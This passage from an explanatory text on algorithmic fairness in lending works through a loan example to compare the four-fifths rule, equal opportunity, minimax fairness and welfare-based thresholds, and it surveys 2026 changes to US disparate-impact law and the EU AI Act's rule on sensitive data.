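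The recovery fails if the records are wrong for more than 57% of B's repayers, because the constrained lender would then refuse band 2 in both groups. It also depends on the two groups really being alike. In the original example, most of A is in the upper bands, and with the same 40% rate of mistakes in the records, an unconstrained lender has a true error of 26.5%. An equal-opportunity constraint raises this to 27.7%, because the lender then refuses most of A's band 2 to match B's lower true positive rate.

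Few real datasets include both biased labels and better ones. Defrance and colleagues used records of 856 school students with two sets of labels, people's guesses about how each student would do and the actual results. They trained models on the guesses. As they strengthened the fairness requirement, accuracy measured against the guesses fell, but accuracy against the actual results rose. Methods with a better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so anyone choosing a method by an ordinary benchmark would have picked the wrong one.

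This is one small dataset, and the guesses were probably more biased than most official records. Defrance and colleagues also acknowledge that some bias probably remains in the actual results. A lender usually has only one set of records and can't tell from those alone whether they are biased. In the variant with identical bands, the records would look the same if members of B really did repay less often in every band, and equal opportunity would then raise the true error from 26% to 28%. To find out, the lender needs outside evidence, such as an audit of a sample of B's recorded defaults.

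## Choosing the level, and whether independence is the right target

A developer who knows the accuracy–fairness frontier still has to choose a point on it. Some developers set the permitted dependence according to law or custom, and others according to the consequences of the decisions. The second approach raises the question of whether equal selection rates are worth pursuing at all.

### The four-fifths rule

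The best-known numerical standard is a bound on a ratio. If A has the higher selection rate, the four-fifths rule requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B) ≥ 0.8 · P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A).

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four American federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, but this is a rule of thumb. Agencies may act on a smaller difference if it is both statistically and practically significant, and may disregard a larger one based on very few people. An employer whose ratio is below four-fifths can still defend the practice.

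As calculated earlier, a lender that is allowed to use S meets the rule by approving 26 of group B's 30 applicants in band 3, which leaves a gap of 0.14 and an error of 25.1%.

The rule allows a gap of one-fifth of the higher selection rate, so it is much stricter for selective decisions. It permits a gap of 0.14 when A's rate is 70% but only 0.02 when A's rate is 10%. The ratio and the gap can also move in opposite directions. A lender that approves only band 1 has selection rates of 40% and 10%, a gap of 0.30 and a ratio of 0.25. If it also approves band 2, the gap widens to 0.40 but the ratio improves to 0.43. The ratio also doesn't measure disparities in refusals. A lender that refuses 5% of A and 10% of B passes easily, although it refuses members of B twice as often.

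In small samples, a fair rule often fails the test by chance. If a rule approves half of each population, the observed ratio in samples of 100 people per group falls below 0.8 about one time in eight. If it approves a tenth of each population, the ratio falls below 0.8 more than half the time.

### Business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives

American disparate-impact law has never required equal selection rates outright. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the three steps of a claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. The plaintiff first shows that a specific policy causes a significant disparity. The employer then shows that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Burrows (2026), a former chair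 of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the central question about any hiring tool is whether it measures what the job requires.

In lending, the third step has become a search over models. The lender trains many candidates and looks for one that predicts repayment about as well as the current model but has a smaller disparity. This is the loss-budget problem described earlier, which minimises δ(f) while allowing the loss to rise by at most a share γ. The legal questions are then how large γ may be and which models count as alternatives.

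Both choices matter in the loan example. If the lender may not use S or a lottery, every other rule has a higher error than the most accurate one, so a budget of zero leaves no alternative. With a budget of 25%, the lender can approve bands 1 to 3, which raises the ratio from 0.43 to 0.67. Meeting the four-fifths rule takes a budget of 89%, or 12% if the lender may use S.

Real lenders have more features and more models to choose from, so they may find models with nearly equal accuracy but different disparities. A budget of exactly zero is then hard to apply, because accuracy is an estimate. If two models disagree on 5% of 10,000 test cases, the difference between their error rates is uncertain by about 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of an error rate of 22.5%. A court that demanded an "equally effective" alternative would have to decide whether a difference within that margin counts.

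The budget should also be measured in the lender's own units, such as profit, because a model that makes slightly more mistakes can be more profitable or much less profitable.

### American law in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely abandoned the disparate-impact standard. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the president ordered agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact claims low priority.

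In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that its interpretations of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, are unconstitutional. The Office called the EEOC's approach a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate" that pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Knappenberger reports that the opinion would narrow each step of a claim. Employers would need to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity. They would also have to prove that their alternative would serve the employer equally well, which amounts to requiring γ = 0.

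The opinion leaves the statute in place. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, as can plaintiffs under state law. The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the Guidelines. According to National Law Review, the official agenda projected that the rescission would be final in November 2026 and take effect from January 2027. The EEOC says the rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

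Credit law has changed further. According to NCLC, a consumer law organisation, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had referred to an "effects test" since 1977. The test allowed a practice with a disparate effect if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a final rule of 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the regulation now states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading.

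The courts will have the chance to decide, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over the rule on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the organisation that represents them. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court read in 2015 as allowing disparate-impact claims.

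The CFPB's rule also limits which solutions a lender may use. To approve 26 of B's applicants in band 3, the lender has to look at S. American credit law had allowed this in special purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for groups with poor access to credit. Under the new rule, these programmes may not select people by race, colour, national origin or sex. If the courts uphold the rule, a lender who wants to reduce a racial gap will mostly have to use blind decision rules, which lose far more accuracy in the loan example.

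The Office of Legal Counsel has a point about incentives, since a bound on selection rates rewards the use of group membership because the most accurate way to comply is to set a separate threshold for each group. A search for less discriminatory alternatives creates less of this pressure, since the lender is expected to change the model only where little predictive performance is lost. But the lender still uses S to compare candidate models, and a court that objected to any race-conscious choice of model could object to that too.

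### Data for measuring bias in the European Union

A bound is of little use to a developer who cannot measure the gap. Measuring it may require sensitive data such as ethnic origin, and European data protection law generally restricts the processing of such data. As an exception, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to process this data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

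The exception applies only under strict conditions. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must limit access and reuse, may not pass the data to others, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Providers do not need the exception for sex or age, which are not among the law's special categories. The provision makes measurement possible but sets no value for ε, leaving the acceptable level to other law and the developer.

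### Choosing the level by its consequences

Economists would start from the value of the decisions themselves. Their argument has three premises:

1. Each decision has consequences for the lender and the applicant, and a planner can put a value on them.
2. The planner may give more weight to benefits for a disadvantaged group.
3. The value of approving someone depends on how likely they are to repay, so better predictions allow better decisions.

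The planner should therefore predict as accurately as possible and then approve everyone whose approval has a positive weighted value. The selection-rate gap results from this choice, and the planner's problem sets no bound on it.

Suppose the planner values one extra approval in B as much as w avoided mistakes. Since each approval adds 1 − 2η expected mistakes, the planner approves a member of B when η > (1 − w)/2. The threshold for A stays at one half.

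| Value of an extra approval in B | Bands approved in B | Selection rates, A and B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1, 2 | 70% and 30% | 22.5% |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 1, 2, 3 | 70% and 60% | 25.5% |
| Above 0.8 | all | 70% and 100% | 41.5% |

No value of w leads to exact parity. To close the last 0.10 of the gap, the lender would have to refuse ten members of A who repay seven times in ten, and nobody in B would gain. A planner would do this only if they valued equality for its own sake. If funds are limited, refusing a loan in A can free money for one in B, but the argument still gives no reason to stop exactly where the rates are equal.

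The middle row covers a wide range of values, so people who disagree about whether an extra approval in B is worth 0.3 or 0.7 avoided mistakes can agree on the same rule. A developer can look for such kinks in a frontier before trying to settle on an exact weight.

*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) concludes that a planner who builds the algorithm has no reason to change how it is trained, however much the planner cares about equity. Equity should affect only how the planner uses the predictions to make decisions. This conclusion challenges most of the methods in this field and agrees with the case for applying separate thresholds to the most accurate scores. It applies less directly where the law forbids using S in decisions, although the optimal blind rule can also be computed from separate predictions of repayment and group membership.

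Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithmic Design: Fairness Versus Accuracy*, also treat the choice as one among points on a frontier, in their case a frontier of group error rates. Its shape depends on whether the inputs favour one group. If each group has a lower error rate than the other under the rule that suits it best, banning group identity as an input is a mistake for every designer they consider, whatever weight that designer puts on fairness.

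Tightening a fairness bound can also leave both groups worse off, as Hu and Chen (2020) found for support vector machines in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*. The same happens in the example of the lender who may not use S or a lottery. When ε falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the most accurate permitted rule changes from approving bands 1, 2 and 3 to approving only bands 1 and 3.

| | Group A, ε = 0.30 | Group A, ε = 0.20 | Group B, ε = 0.30 | Group B, ε = 0.20 |
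|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 90% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| People who get a loan and repay | 65 | 44 | 35 | 21 |
| Error | 26% | 38% | 29% | 37% |

The tighter bound costs B 14 good loans and A 21. A regulator who saw only the gap would record an improvement.

These arguments are strongest when the planner also makes the decisions. A regulator usually cannot see a lender's probabilities and may not trust the lender to report them, but it can easily check selection rates, so a bound can be a reasonable second-best instrument. The regulator should still monitor how many people in each group receive loans and repay them, because a lender can satisfy the bound by harming both groups.

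### Other quantities to protect

One way to avoid making a group worse off for the sake of equality is to protect the worst-off group directly. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, minimise the highest error rate of any group instead of requiring equal error rates. If some model gives all groups the same error rate g, the minimax model's highest error rate is at most g, so no group has a higher error rate than it would under the equal-error model.

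The lender's most accurate rule has error rates of 22% in A and 23% in B. Exact equality at 23% would require one extra mistake per 100 people in A, which helps nobody. The minimax criterion accepts the original rule. Diana and colleagues also give a relaxed version that minimises overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen ceiling. Like the reductions approach, it retrains the model repeatedly with different group weights, and it does not need S when making decisions.

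Error rates may be the wrong target, though. The lender's rule is almost perfect by the minimax criterion, yet it approves 70% of one group and 30% of the other. If people care mainly about receiving loans, a criterion based on mistakes doesn't address their complaint. Applying minimax to false positive rates alone doesn't help either, because refusing everyone brings those rates to zero.

Groups with equal approval rates can also receive unequal benefits. Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, let the developer define the benefit of each decision and require the groups' average benefits to differ by at most ε. In their synthetic example, two groups had the same chance of approval, but one asked for $50,000 more per loan. Equalised odds left a difference of $25,384 in average funding. Their method removed it and lost less than one percentage point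 of accuracy.

Adjusting for the benefit is a linear program, so it is no harder to solve than adjusting for approvals. Deciding what counts as a benefit is harder. To equalise funding in the example, the lender has to approve fewer people from the group that asks for more. That would seem unfair to someone who thinks applicants should get the amount they ask for if they can repay it.

### Loans that people cannot repay

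Approving a loan can harm the borrower. In Liu and colleagues' model of credit scores, a borrower who repays gains 75 points, one who defaults loses 150, and an applicant who is refused keeps the same score. A loan therefore raises the expected score only if the probability of repayment exceeds two-thirds.

These numbers give an expected gain of 52.5 points in the lender's band 1 and 7.5 in band 2, and an expected loss of 60 points in band 3. The table shows how B's average score changes when the lender may use S.

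| Rule | B's selection rate | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 30% | +6.8 |
| Approve 11 of B's 30 applicants in band 3 | 41% | about 0 |
| Four-fifths rule | 56% | −8.9 |
| Exact parity | 60% | −11.3 |

Both the four-fifths rule and exact parity leave B with a lower average score than if the lender had made no loans. The people who repay still benefit, but 18 of the 30 borrowers in band 3 default.

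The example is harsher than a typical bank's situation, because its lending cut-off of one half is below the borrower's break-even point of two-thirds. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's cut-off is above the borrower's break-even point, since a bank loses the whole loan in a default and earns only the interest otherwise. Under this assumption, a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's average score, but it may lend too little, in which case a fairness constraint can help.

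Group size also affects how much B gains. Suppose a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns. Without a constraint, the lender approves only band 1, and B's average score rises by 5.3 points. If the groups are the same size, the most profitable common selection rate can be anywhere from 10% to 30%, and B gains between 5.3 and 6.8 points. If B makes up only 18% of applicants, the most profitable common rate is 40%, because the lender would rather take losses on the smaller group than turn away profitable customers in A. B's gain then falls to 0.8 points.

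Liu and colleagues simulated lending using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18% black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a good loan, equal selection rates harmed black applicants by lowering their average score. Equal opportunity changed that average by about as much as profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent so cautiously that neither criterion lowered the average.

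Equal opportunity is not always the safer choice, since Liu and colleagues prove that it can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. This happens when, without the constraint, the bank would lend to a smaller share of that group than of the other group, but to a larger share of its members who would repay. That is possible if the disadvantaged group's scores are very unequal.

Their model has limits that favour caution about lending. It counts no harm from a refusal, although a refused applicant may lose a home or a business opportunity, and it covers only one round of lending. If a bank's scores underestimate one group's ability to repay, the bank lends that group too little, and a parity constraint then helps under a wider range of conditions.

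### The case against equal selection rates

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) makes a more general objection. If the estimated probabilities are accurate and the losses from a decision are the same for everyone, a single threshold treats people with equal risk equally. Selection rates will still differ whenever the groups have different distributions of risk, so the gap does not show that the threshold is unfair. Differences in error rates do not show this either, because error rates average over people far from the threshold as well as those close to it.

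The loan example shows how far parity can depart from equal treatment. The table compares three rules that use S or may use it.

| | Most accurate | Four-fifths rule | Exact parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, A and B | 70% and 30% | 70% and 56% | 60% and 60% |
| True positive rates, A and B | 0.86 and 0.59 | 0.86 and 0.86 | 0.76 and 0.90 |
| Defaults among approved applicants, A and B | 19% and 23% | 19% and 40% | 17% and 42% |

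Exact parity reverses the gap in true positive rates. An applicant in A who would repay has a 0.76 chance of getting a loan, compared with 0.90 in B. The lender refuses some applicants in A who have a 70% chance of repaying, and approves applicants in B who have a 40% chance.

The four-fifths rule happens to make the true positive rates almost equal here, though it would not with other distributions. Someone who believes in equal opportunity may therefore prefer a selection-rate gap of about 0.13 to a gap of zero. A smaller ε is not always fairer, so there can be a reason to relax the bound even when doing so doesn't improve accuracy.

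### When parity is still defensible

The critique's first premise is often doubtful. When the recorded outcomes are biased against a group, a model that predicts them accurately will mispredict the true outcomes. The lender also observes repayment only among the applicants it approves, so if it always refuses those in B's band 3, it never learns whether their estimated repayment rate of 0.4 is right. Approving some of them would provide evidence, but slowly, since thirty loans would estimate the rate only to within about 18 percentage points. The missing repayment data is a reason to run a limited trial, but not to keep selection rates equal once the trial has confirmed the estimate.

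One can also defend independence by accepting the probabilities but objecting to how they arose. Suppose many people in B are in band 3 because earlier lenders refused their families, who then built up no savings or credit history. The single threshold is accurate, but it passes the effects of the earlier refusals on to the next generation. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' argument takes the distributions of risk as given, so it does not address this objection.

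Whether parity is the right remedy depends on how selection affects people. Liu and colleagues discuss an earlier labour-market model by Hu and Chen in which demographic parity in temporary jobs leads to a fair long-run equilibrium in permanent ones. In that model, being selected improves people's later prospects. A loan that ends in default worsens the borrower's prospects, so someone who wants to repair past exclusion from credit might help B's band 3 more with lower interest rates, smaller first loans or grants.

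Advertising is a more favourable case for parity. Liu and colleagues mention the computer advertisements of the 1980s, which targeted men and arguably contributed to today's gender gap in computing. Accurate predictions of interest would have reproduced the gender difference, because interest depended partly on who had seen earlier advertisements. Showing the advertisements equally to men and women would have cost some sales at first, but it would have done almost no harm to readers who weren't interested.
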